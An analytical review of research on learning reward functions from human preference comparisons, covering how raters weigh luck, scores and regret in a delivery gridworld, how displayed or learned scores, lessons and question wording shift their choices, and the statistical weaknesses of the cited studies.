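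This is a problem for an algorithm that assumes raters follow regret, because it will treat a lucky result as evidence of a good decision. Good and bad luck may partly cancel out over many clips of the same risky action, but rare disasters are harder to deal with. If an action fails 8% of the time, a set of 20 clips has about a one in five chance of containing no failures, and raters who judge by results would see little wrong with the action.

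The bias may be weaker when people compare clips than when they rate single decisions. A rater who sees the same gamble win in one clip and lose in the other might notice that the two differ only in luck. But most pairs would not match so closely. A simple precaution is to end each clip before the result appears, so that raters judge only the decision.

Printing the regret beside the clip is another option, but it may not be enough to stop the outcome from swaying raters, since the people in these studies knew the odds and were still swayed by the result. The delivery game involved no chance, so it can't show whether a regret figure would do better.

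## Why the displays require the reward that is being learned

A regret figure might keep raters from being swayed by luck, but calculating it requires a reward function. In a real project, the raters are there to provide that function.

### What the designer must already have

To print scores, the designer must already know the weights that the algorithm is supposed to infer from the raters' choices. Regret figures also require the best policy, which the designer could simply install in the van. A designer with only the reward function would still have to train the van, but ordinary reinforcement learning does that without raters. Choices that raters copy from the displayed scores wouldn't make training easier, because they show only which of two clips scored higher, and the designer can already give the algorithm every clip's exact score.

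A rater who just copies the display adds nothing about what they want themselves. Let $d$ be the figures on the screen, and let $r$ and $r'$ be two reward functions that the rater might hold. For a rater who only copies,

$$P(\text{choice}\mid d, r)=P(\text{choice}\mid d, r')$$

so no number of choices can tell the algorithm which of the two is right. It will still learn a reward function from the choices, but that will be the designer's own reward function, handed back by the rater.

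Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues accept this and present the display as a proof of concept, because the knowledge it requires is "untenable in real-world preference elicitation". A display can still make sense if the designer's reward function is only an approximation. Cao and colleagues wanted people to supply what the simulator's totals missed, so volunteers were most useful to them when they disagreed with the totals on the screen.

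### Teaching a reward and then hiding it

The display experiment was possible only because the experimenters had chosen the reward function themselves. Knox and colleagues describe this as a common pattern for studying algorithms that learn from human judgement. Experimenters teach people a measure of performance, pay them according to it, or both. The people then give feedback to an algorithm that cannot access the measure, and the experimenters use the measure to score the result. In the 2022 study, raters learned the reward function but received a flat payment regardless of their choices.

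Robotics researchers use the same pattern. In *Reward Learning with Intractable Normalizing Functions* (2023), ten people saw the movement they should teach a robot and then corrected its attempts. The researchers measured the distance between the reward parameters they had assigned and the ones the robot inferred. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), participants heard four objectives for a robot arm, such as keeping a mug upright and away from a laptop, and then demonstrated the task. In one condition, they first watched the robot act on what it had learned so far. The researchers scored the learned reward by the movements it selected.

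This pattern lets researchers check what people respond to. Knox and colleagues could calculate the start value, score and end value of every clip in the 2022 data only because they knew the reward. They then fitted a formula that gave each of these its own weight. Partial return corresponds to weights of 0, 1 and 0, and regret to −1, 1 and 1. The best-fitting weights, scaled so that the score's weight was 1, were −0.53, 1 and 0.94. Raters therefore cared almost as much about where the van ended up as about the score, but only about half as much about where it had started.

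The pattern can't show whether raters adopted the taught reward as their own. Even this flexible formula had a loss of 0.548, only slightly below the regret model's. Mistakes and "same" answers probably explain much of the remaining loss, but personal taste might too. A rater who dislikes brick roads more than the taught reward penalizes them will make choices that don't fit that reward. These choices count as errors in the experiment, but in a real project they would be the information the designer wanted.

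Displayed numbers may also override a taught reward more easily than a rater's own preferences. A person who learned ten minutes ago that coins are worth 1 has little reason to doubt a number on a screen, but someone judging how a robot should move around their own kitchen might often disagree with it.

Another problem with the display experiment is that the reward was only partly hidden. The algorithm had no direct access to it, but the screen showed raters values computed from it, and their choices passed that information to the algorithm. A rater who learned nothing from the training and always picked the higher score would have matched the partial-return model on every pair with different scores. The better learned rewards in the display groups therefore show that information from the screen reached the algorithm through the raters, but not that the screen helped raters express something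 they already wanted.

Experimenters could test whether raters use their own judgement or copy the displayed figures by teaching one reward and displaying figures from another, for example one that sets coins at −1. Choices that matched the taught reward would then reflect judgement, while choices that matched the displayed figures would reflect copying. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues displayed only correct figures, so their results can't distinguish judgement from copying.

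### Displaying the reward learned so far

The interface could avoid this problem by displaying the learned reward instead of the true one. After the first batch of choices, the algorithm has a rough reward function. The interface could show raters scores from this function while they make more choices, and the algorithm could then retrain and update the scores. The display would gradually improve if raters corrected the mistakes they saw, but they may copy the mistakes instead.

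Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rater's own reward would make them pick clip A with probability 0.88, but the learned reward ranks the two clips in the wrong order and gives A only 0.12. The rater uses their own judgement on one choice in four and otherwise follows the display, picking A with the displayed probability of 0.12. Overall, they pick A with probability 0.25 × 0.88 + 0.75 × 0.12 = 0.31.

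Suppose also that the algorithm retrains on enough fresh choices to learn this figure exactly. The display now gives A 0.31, so the next batch of choices gives 0.45, and the one after that 0.56. If $h$ is the rater's own probability, $c$ is the rate of copying and $p_k$ is the displayed probability after $k$ rounds, then

$$p_{k+1}=(1-c)\,h+c\,p_k \qquad\text{and}\qquad h-p_k=c^k\,(h-p_0)$$

Each round multiplies the error by the rate of copying, here 0.75. The learned reward ranks A above B after three rounds and comes within 0.05 of the right probability after ten. If the rater always copies, $c$ is 1 and the error never shrinks. Without a display, the first round would have given 0.88, so in this example the display only slows learning.

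The outcome is worse if raters pick the clip with the higher score, as people who see two scores probably would. Raters then choose clip A only when they ignore the display and prefer A, which has a probability of 0.25 × 0.88 = 0.22. The retrained reward still ranks B first, so the error repeats in every later round. With these numbers, retraining corrects the error only if raters copy the scores less than about 43% of the time. One of the earlier estimates for the delivery game was above that threshold, with 52% of raters always following the score. Those scores were correct, though, and raters might trust bad ones less.

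Reusing old data also slows the correction. Many algorithms train on all the choices collected so far, including those that raters made while looking at earlier, worse displays. The table compares the three cases, assuming that every round adds the same large number of choices:

| Round | Fresh choices only | All choices so far | Rater picks the higher number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
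| 1 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.22 |

When the algorithm keeps all the data, it takes seven rounds to rank A first and more than 20,000 to come within 0.05 of the right probability. Old choices are harmless if raters made them without a display.

Small batches are also a problem because the display carries each batch's random error into the next, so an unlucky early batch can affect the figures for several rounds. With 20 fresh choices per round and a copying rate of 0.75, the typical random error eventually grows to about 1.5 times what it would be without a display.

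In real learning, unlike in this example, good choices on other pairs could correct the mistake on this one, because a reward function uses the same weights for every pair. If raters see for themselves in an easy pair that a coin is worth a short detour, the coin's weight will improve for every pair. Copied mistakes also spread to other pairs through the shared weights.

In principle, the algorithm could correct for copying if the copying rate is known. If raters follow the display three times in four, the corrected probability is (0.31 − 0.09) / 0.25 = 0.88. But estimating this figure as precisely as without a display would take about 32 times as many choices. The copying rate must also be accurate, because an assumed rate of 0.8 would give an impossible probability of 1.07.

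Copying also hides disagreement between raters. Suppose a second rater wants the opposite and would pick A 12% of the time. Without a display, the two raters are 76 percentage points apart. With the display at 0.12, the first picks A 31% of the time and the second 12%, so the gap shrinks to 19 points. A designer looking at these choices might conclude that people mostly agree.

Regret figures based on a learned reward can go even further wrong. If the algorithm learned almost perfect weights for the delivery game but valued a coin at 1.1 instead of 1, a van that circled over coins would gain 0.1 on every move, forever. The best possible score would have no upper limit, so the regret screen could not show a number. The researchers' discount factor of 0.999 would make the total finite, at about 100, but that is still twice the reward for reaching the goal. The screen would then show an opportunity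 cost for clip A's perfect drive towards the goal.

### How people respond to what a model has learned

Sühr, Samadi and Farronato (2024) analyse a similar loop in *A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration*. A company shows people a model's suggested answers, people submit their own, and the company trains the next model to match those answers. The loop settles at a stable point, where people's answers are as good as the model's. There can be several stable points, some much worse than others, and a company that doesn't know the right answers can't tell which one it has reached. In the example above, raters who pick the higher number produce two stable points, with probabilities of 0.22 and 0.97 for clip A, and the first display determines which one the loop reaches.

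To see how people respond to suggestions of different quality, the researchers asked 1,408 people to pack a knapsack, choosing from 18 items to get the highest total value within a weight limit, and analysed data from 1,289 of them. People without suggestions achieved 90.9% of the best possible value on average. Those who saw suggestions from the worst model, which achieved about 72% alone, averaged 89.4%. Those who saw suggestions from the best model, which achieved 92% alone, averaged 92.6%.

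A difference of 20 points between the models therefore changed people's results by only about 3 points. If that ratio were a rate of copying, around 0.16, errors would disappear within a few rounds. But the knapsack task makes bad suggestions easy to reject, because the screen shows the true value of both the suggestion and the person's own answer. A rater who sees a learned score for a clip has no true score to compare it with. Even with both values on the screen, some people in the knapsack task submitted an answer worse than the suggestion.

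Sühr and colleagues also didn't run the loop. They trained their models on perfect solutions instead of people's answers, and estimated from the results that the loop would settle at around 92% of the best value. They warn that models trained on human answers would probably develop differently.

People may keep trusting a display that has been wrong. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), annotators checked ten tables that an AI model had already labelled. The accuracy of the labels in the first three tables didn't affect how they handled the other seven. Annotators who liked AI less were more accurate because they left fewer of its errors uncorrected. If raters differ in this way, a designer could look for those who copy the display least, or show the learned scores to only some raters and use the others as a check.

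Researchers have also tried to reveal a learned reward through the choice of clips rather than numbers. *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) points out that people get a sense of what a robot has learned by watching the behaviour they are judging. But clips that are useful to the algorithm can give the wrong impression. In *Here's What I've Learned*, Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey (2021) give the example of a robot that has learned where to stack dishes but not how high to carry them. To learn about height, it might show one clip in which it carries the dishes low and stacks them, and another in which it carries them high and never stacks them. A person who sees both may think the robot is still confused about stacking.

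The method selects pairs of trajectories that both teach the robot something and reveal what it has learned. Ten people taught a robot arm three tasks, answering eight questions per task with this method and eight with a standard one. They found this method's questions easier to answer and more revealing (p < 0.01 for both). Their ratings of the robot's final learned behaviour didn't differ significantly between the methods (p = 0.233).

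Revealing the learned reward did no obvious harm, which is mildly encouraging. But the study had only ten participants, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect, and they rated the final behaviour themselves instead of teaching a reward that researchers could score. Habibian and colleagues also ran simulations, in which the robot learned about as fast with either method. However, the simulated people answered only according to their own preferences, whatever they had learned about the robot, so the simulations assumed that people don't copy the reward they are shown.

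*Iterative Teacher-Aware Learning* (2021) comes closer to displaying the learned reward. People received a 5-by-5 map with good, bad and neutral squares and had to teach it to a learning algorithm. At each step they saw the algorithm's current version of the map and ten arrows showing possible moves, and picked the arrow that would help the algorithm most. An algorithm that took into account that people picked the arrows to teach it learned better on every map than one that treated the arrows as ordinary examples. People saw the algorithm's current map in both cases, so the study doesn't show how much the display helped.

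The study does suggest a better use for a learned reward, which is to help raters find the algorithm's mistakes. Its participants had the correct map in front of them and used the display this way, so they had no reason to copy it. A rater with firm views might do the same with learned scores, but the algorithm would have to account for this. If a rater picks a clip to correct a mistake, an algorithm that treats this as an ordinary choice may overestimate how much the rater likes the clip. Something similar can happen without a display. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite research in which people who believed they were training an AI system sometimes overrode their own judgement to teach it a norm.

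None of these studies compared raters who saw learned scores with raters who saw only the clips. Such a comparison would need a taught reward, a learned reward with known mistakes and several rounds of retraining.

### Displays that need less of the reward

Designers often know part of the reward. A delivery company, for example, knows what fuel costs but not how much its customers dislike a van that cuts through their street. The interface could show the fuel cost of each clip and let the rater judge the rest, and the algorithm could fix the fuel weight and learn the others. But raters might treat the displayed part as the whole reward. If clip B's screen showed only its +3 for coins, a rater might forget that the van was driving away from its goal.

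Showing only the known terms works for scores because a score is a sum. Regret doesn't split up this way. Whether a detour for a coin is a mistake depends on both the fuel it uses and what the coin is worth, so the designer can't work out even part of the regret from the fuel penalty alone. The designer could still show how much fuel the van would use after the clip ends if it followed a stated policy, because the value of a fixed policy is also a sum.

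A designer may know which features to count without knowing their weights. In *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018), the robot starts with a list of features that people can understand. It learns their weights by asking people to compare behaviours and say which features matter. An interface could show only the feature counts, such as "three moves, three coins", but raters might then pay too little attention to a feature missing from the list.

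Another option is to show the full figures only in a practice task, where the designer knows the reward. The training interface in *Training People to Reward Robots* (2025) shows the ideal reward as a blue bar next to the red bar that the person controls. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020) let people see what the robot had learned from them in a practice task, but not in the three real tasks until they had finished all three. Raters then can't copy the figures when they make the choices that the algorithm learns from. This option helps only if people apply what they practised to a task with a different reward.

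A display of outcomes doesn't need a reward function, because the rater decides how much each outcome matters. It needs only a complete recording or, for outcomes that haven't happened yet, a simulator that raters can trust. A simulator's mistakes can mislead raters as badly as a wrong score can, but designers can test a simulator against real events without knowing anyone's reward function. They can check a learned score only against what people want.

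## Teaching and question wording as substitutes for the display

In a real project, designers have no correct figures to show beside each clip, but they can still train raters beforehand or change the question. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested both approaches after the display experiment. In one experiment, people learned to work out the score or the regret, then judged clips without seeing the figures. In another, only the wording of the question changed. Two follow-ups tested the training in a new game and the question wording in a game involving chance.

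The table shows noiseless accuracy under the rule the researchers wanted to encourage. The last column compares how often the algorithm learned near-optimal driving from each group's choices.

| What changed | Rule | Control group | Influenced group | Learned reward, compared with control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lesson, same game | Score | 53.7% | 75.5% | worse |
| Lesson, same game | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% | better |
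| Lesson, new game | Score | 60.0% | 86.3% | better |
| Lesson, new game | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% | better |
| Question | Score | 54.8% | 65.2% | better |
| Question | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% | better |
| Question, game with chance | Change in expected return | 67.8% | 69.4% | better |
| Question, game with chance | Regret | 65.9% | 61.2% | mixed |

### Teaching the rule

The teaching experiment had three groups of 10 people, recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research studies. People in the score group saw their "score so far" while they drove on practice maps, then calculated it for three clips and got feedback. They then judged 18 practice pairs, the first six without guidance. After those six, they learned that the better path is always the one with the higher score so far, and they got feedback on the other twelve. The instructions also warned them against picking a path because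 the van looked likely to score more later.

The regret group practiced on the same pairs but learned to pick the path with the "biggest possible final score", which is the score so far plus the most the van could still earn. Both clips in a pair started in the same place, so the clip with the higher possible final score had less regret. Comparing these scores was simpler than reading the three figures on the regret display.

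Everyone then judged 50 pairs on the delivery map with no figures and no feedback, but the on-screen question still named the rule for the score and regret groups. The score group answered "which path has the highest score so far?", and the regret group answered a similar question about the biggest possible final score. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" The results therefore show the combined effect of the lesson and the question wording.

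Answering the score group's question is also closer to doing arithmetic than to stating a preference. The control group had seen the "score so far" while driving, so they would have understood the question too. Another group given that question but no lesson would have shown how much the lesson added.

The lesson made people more willing to answer. The control group chose "can't tell" for 27 of its 500 pairs, compared with 3 for the score group and 9 for the regret group.

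As with the displays, the lessons might simply have taught people the game better. But a better grasp of the game can't explain why the regret model fitted the score group's choices worse than the control group's. The regret lesson improved the fit of both models, so people who learned it may have switched rules, or they may just have become better at judging routes.

The filter for careless raters removed 9 of 19 people from the control group, 9 of 19 from the score group, and only 1 of 11 from the regret group. If the lessons had no effect on who failed, the regret group would lose so few people only about 2% of the time. Perhaps its lesson prepared people better for the quiz. Either way, comparing the control and regret groups may understate the regret lesson's effect, because the filter left only the more careful half of the control group but nearly all of the regret group.

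### Which rule people accept

After the main task, the researchers asked people how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed). The average was 4.2 for the score rule and 6.3 for the regret rule. The researchers report no significance test for this gap, but it is about 3.7 standard errors based on their variances, which is large for two groups of 10. In the new game, the averages were 4.8 and 6.6, respectively (p < 0.05).

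People in both groups had just heard that their rule was correct, which probably raised the ratings. Even so, people who had learned the score rule agreed with it only about half the time, which fits the earlier finding that raters without figures lean towards regret. So the score lesson got people to give answers they often thought were wrong. They did this for 50 pairs, but raters who work for weeks without feedback might drift back to their own view.

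The people who gave the regret rule its high rating had learned to compare final scores in a game without chance, so their ratings don't show whether they would accept that a gamble was a good decision after watching it lose. In the medical study by Aiyer and colleagues, most people thought results should count.

### The same lesson in a new game

A lesson is more useful if it carries over to tasks where nobody can calculate the figures. To test whether theirs did, the researchers gave 30 other people the same lessons in the delivery game and then introduced a space game with different rewards. The goal is to get a spaceship to Earth, which gives +50, and avoid a failure that gives −100. An ordinary move gives −5 and a move into an asteroid field gives −15, while gold adds 3 and space junk takes away 1.

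The score rule carried over very well to the space game, where 86.3% of choices matched it, a higher share than in the delivery game. The rewards may explain the difference. In the delivery game, a roadblock on plain road gives the same −2 as a stretch of brick, so different paths often tie. In the space game, every combination of surface and object has its own value, so fewer pairs should tie and the better score should be easier to see. The control group's choices also matched the score more often in the space game.

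The regret rule did not carry over. The group that had learned it matched regret 72.6% of the time, and the control group 72.9%. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect fatigue, because people had to learn two games and a demanding calculation. Their survey partly supports this. On a scale from 1 (very easy) to 7 (very difficult), people rated the difficulty of staying focused 2.4 after the regret lesson and 1.2 after the score lesson. They rated their own ability to work out the figure 4.6 out of 7 after the regret lesson and 6.0 after the score lesson. Both differences were significant (p < 0.05), and neither appeared in the experiment with only one game.

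But a rating of 2.4 is still near the easy end of the scale, so these people don't seem to have been exhausted. The ability ratings suggest a simpler explanation. Adding up a score takes the same skill in both games, but working out the biggest possible final score requires finding the best route, and practice at that in the delivery game may not help much once the rewards change. More practice in the space game would help if the problem is skill, and a break before the main task would help if it is fatigue.

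The control group already followed regret fairly closely, so there may also have been little room for improvement. The researchers add that the control group fitted the regret model better than the score group fitted the partial-return model. The control group's loss was indeed lower, but so was its noiseless accuracy, at 72.9% compared with 86.3% for the score group.

The researchers suggest teaching people to judge regret by quick intuition instead of calculation, but they have not yet tested this. It is also unknown whether either lesson works when people have not been taught the reward. Participants in this experiment still learned the exact reward for each type of cell in the space game, whereas a rater judging how a robot should tidy a kitchen has no such numbers to add up.

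### Changing only the question

In the question experiment, the researchers taught neither rule. The three groups of nine people had the same training as the control group in the teaching experiment and differed only in the question they answered. The researchers again asked the control group "Which path do you prefer?" They asked another group "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" to encourage the score rule, and the third group "Which path reflects better decision-making?" to encourage the regret rule.

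The question about immediate outcomes raised accuracy by 10.4 points (p = 0.016). The question about decision-making made no clear difference (p = 0.71). Accuracy fell from 69.9% to 68.7%, although the paper's results table marks this as a slight improvement. People who leaned towards regret may already have read "prefer" as a question about good decisions, so the new wording would have added no information.

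The filter removed 33 of the 60 participants. The researchers stopped at nine people per group because, by the time the pool of available people might have changed, they hadn't found a tenth person in the decision-making group who passed.

The follow-up used the version of the delivery game with random tunnels. Entering a tunnel is a good gamble far from the goal and a bad one close to it. Ten people per group answered the neutral question, the decision-making question or a third one, "Which path do you prefer to start with?" The third question was meant to make people consider both what the van earned and where it ended up.

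Neither new question significantly moved choices towards its target. With the decision-making question, accuracy under the regret model even fell by 4.7 points. But Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that the "start with" question, which targeted the change in expected return, significantly moved choices towards regret. They give the p-value as below 0.05 in one place and below 0.01 in another.

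This unintended shift may be partly a product of the test. The researchers used a Wilcoxon test, which compares the two groups pair by pair and normally drops pairs that don't differ. Under the change-in-expected-return model, the test statistic and p-value imply that about 118 pairs differed. Under the regret model, the same answers gave a statistic so large that at least 326 pairs must have differed. Most of the extra differences probably come from pairs that both groups answered alike, where the model gave different probabilities only because the researchers had fitted a separate reward scale to each group. A small difference in scale could then look like hundreds of small shifts in the same direction.

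Whatever caused the shift, the tunnel experiment shows the risk of choosing a question by how it sounds. The researchers picked the wordings for the original question experiment by proposing candidates and voting among themselves. A short pilot in which people explain how they understood each question could reveal a wording that people read differently.

### What the algorithm learned

The score lesson produced one of the largest gains in conformance but also the only clearly worse learned reward. The data had few pairs in which one clip ends early, and adding 50 of them with calculated answers improved the results. The control group's results improved too, so the improvement shows that the data lacked these pairs, not that the lesson helped. The answers were also calculated from the taught reward, which would be unknown in a real project. Designers could instead have raters judge enough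 clips that end early.

In their results table, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues report more aligned reward functions for three of the four lessons, but they mark the score lesson as having the opposite effect. This contradicts their conclusion that all of the training-based interventions led to more aligned reward functions.

The regret lesson in the new game and the decision-making question both led to better driving than their control groups' choices did, even though neither made people follow regret more often. These raters may have made as many mistakes as the control groups, but on less important pairs. The improvements could also be due to chance, since each curve depends on nine or ten people and the researchers again compared the curves by eye. Together with the score lesson, these results suggest that conformance is an unreliable guide to the learned reward, at least with a few hundred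 choices.

A robotics study gives better evidence that wording can improve a learned reward. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), 12 people compared movements of a simulated robot arm carrying coffee. Everyone heard the same four objectives, such as keeping the cup upright and staying away from a laptop. In some conditions, a message also named the objective the robot was uncertain about. Each person tried every condition. After 10 questions per task, the learned reward was significantly better with the message (p < 0.001). People also found the questions easier and the workload lower with it.

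The message changed what people looked at, whereas the wordings in the delivery game changed how they weighed the present against the future. The algorithm accounted for this by assuming that people who saw the message ignored everything else. That assumption had a drawback in simulations where the robot was unsure about only one objective. The benefit peaked after a few questions and then declined, because the answers contained no information about how to balance that objective against the others. Some participants noticed the same problem, and one wasn't sure "how much to prioritize" the named objective.

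The message didn't require the correct reward, but the experimenters gave it an advantage by telling the system which objective the robot had learned badly. In practice, the robot would have to identify that objective itself and could direct people's attention to the wrong one.

### How much of the display's effect remained

In the display experiment, showing the figures raised accuracy by 26.7 points for the score and 19.9 points for regret. Lessons in the same game raised it by 21.8 and 6.6 points, or about four-fifths and one-third as much. Yet all of these groups ended up between 75% and 76%, so final accuracy was about the same with lessons as with the display.

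The two comparisons disagree because their control groups differed. In the display experiment's control group, 55.9% of choices matched regret, compared with 68.8% in the teaching experiment's. Participants in the display experiment came from Mechanical Turk and answered "Which shows better behavior?" about pairs that the researchers had selected to separate the two rules. Those in the teaching experiment came from Prolific, answered a different question and judged mostly random driving. Any of these changes could have raised the control group's rate and left less room for an increase.

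It is safer to compare the lessons with the question experiment, because both used the same map, website and set of pairs, and their control groups' accuracy was within about one point for each rule. In this comparison, the question about immediate outcomes had about half the effect of the score lesson and its pointed question. The researchers paid $3.75 per person for the question experiment instead of $7.50, because people finished in about half the time.

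All of these estimates come from very few people. In the earlier worst case, where each person counts as a single observation, the gap was about 3.0 standard errors for the score display but is only about 1.0 for the score lesson, although the true uncertainty is probably much smaller. The researchers chose the number of pairs by checking how many choices they needed to tell the display groups from the control group, which doesn't show how many people they needed.

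The printed p-values for accuracy are inconclusive because some of them don't match the percentages. For the regret lesson, the paper gives 0.0025, but a standard test on the number of choices gives between 0.02 and 0.03. For the score lesson in the new game, the appendix gives 0.049 and the results table gives less than 0.01. A gap of 26 percentage points across almost 500 choices per group should give a far smaller value than either. The score lesson's effect is large enough to be credible despite such errors, but the gain from the regret lesson is less certain.

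### Preference collection as survey design

If a few words can move answers by 10 points, collecting preferences is much like running a survey. D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026), in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, argue that RLHF combines survey research with content moderation, because raters receive instructions in advance about what counts as good behaviour. (Booth also co-wrote the display study.) They find that current practice falls short of survey standards in several ways, including construct validity (whether a question measures what it is supposed to measure). The "start with" question may be a small example of this problem. They also call for more openness about how companies select and instruct raters.

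All of these interventions are supposed to leave people's reward functions alone, but the survey view also raises doubts about whether people have stable ones. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people often build a judgement on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. They looked at ratings of how harmful requests to an AI were, on a scale from 0 to 100. When the same person rated two requests with the same meaning but different wording, the ratings differed by more than 30 points 16.7% of the time.

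That figure comes from only three pairs of requests, and the wording changed in the requests, not in the question. It still matters here because the delivery game avoided the problem by teaching everyone a reward function. When people have no settled view, a lesson or a leading question could create the preference that the algorithm then learns. Designers could check for this by asking some raters about the same clips again weeks later, with neutral wording.

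Designers can also change the form of the answer. *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (Ou, Mayer and colleagues, 2026) compared six ways for people to judge text summaries or edited photos, with 360 participants. It recommends letting people rank several options at once and leave gaps between them to show how much better one is than another. For the photos, this interface beat all the others on the quality the system estimated from people's answers. For the summaries, its lead over the two other ranking interfaces was not statistically significant.

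The gaps could supply the information about the size of differences that exact score displays may remove, though nobody in that study judged an agent's behaviour. A rater who can place two clips close together or far apart gives the algorithm this information directly, without seeing reward figures.
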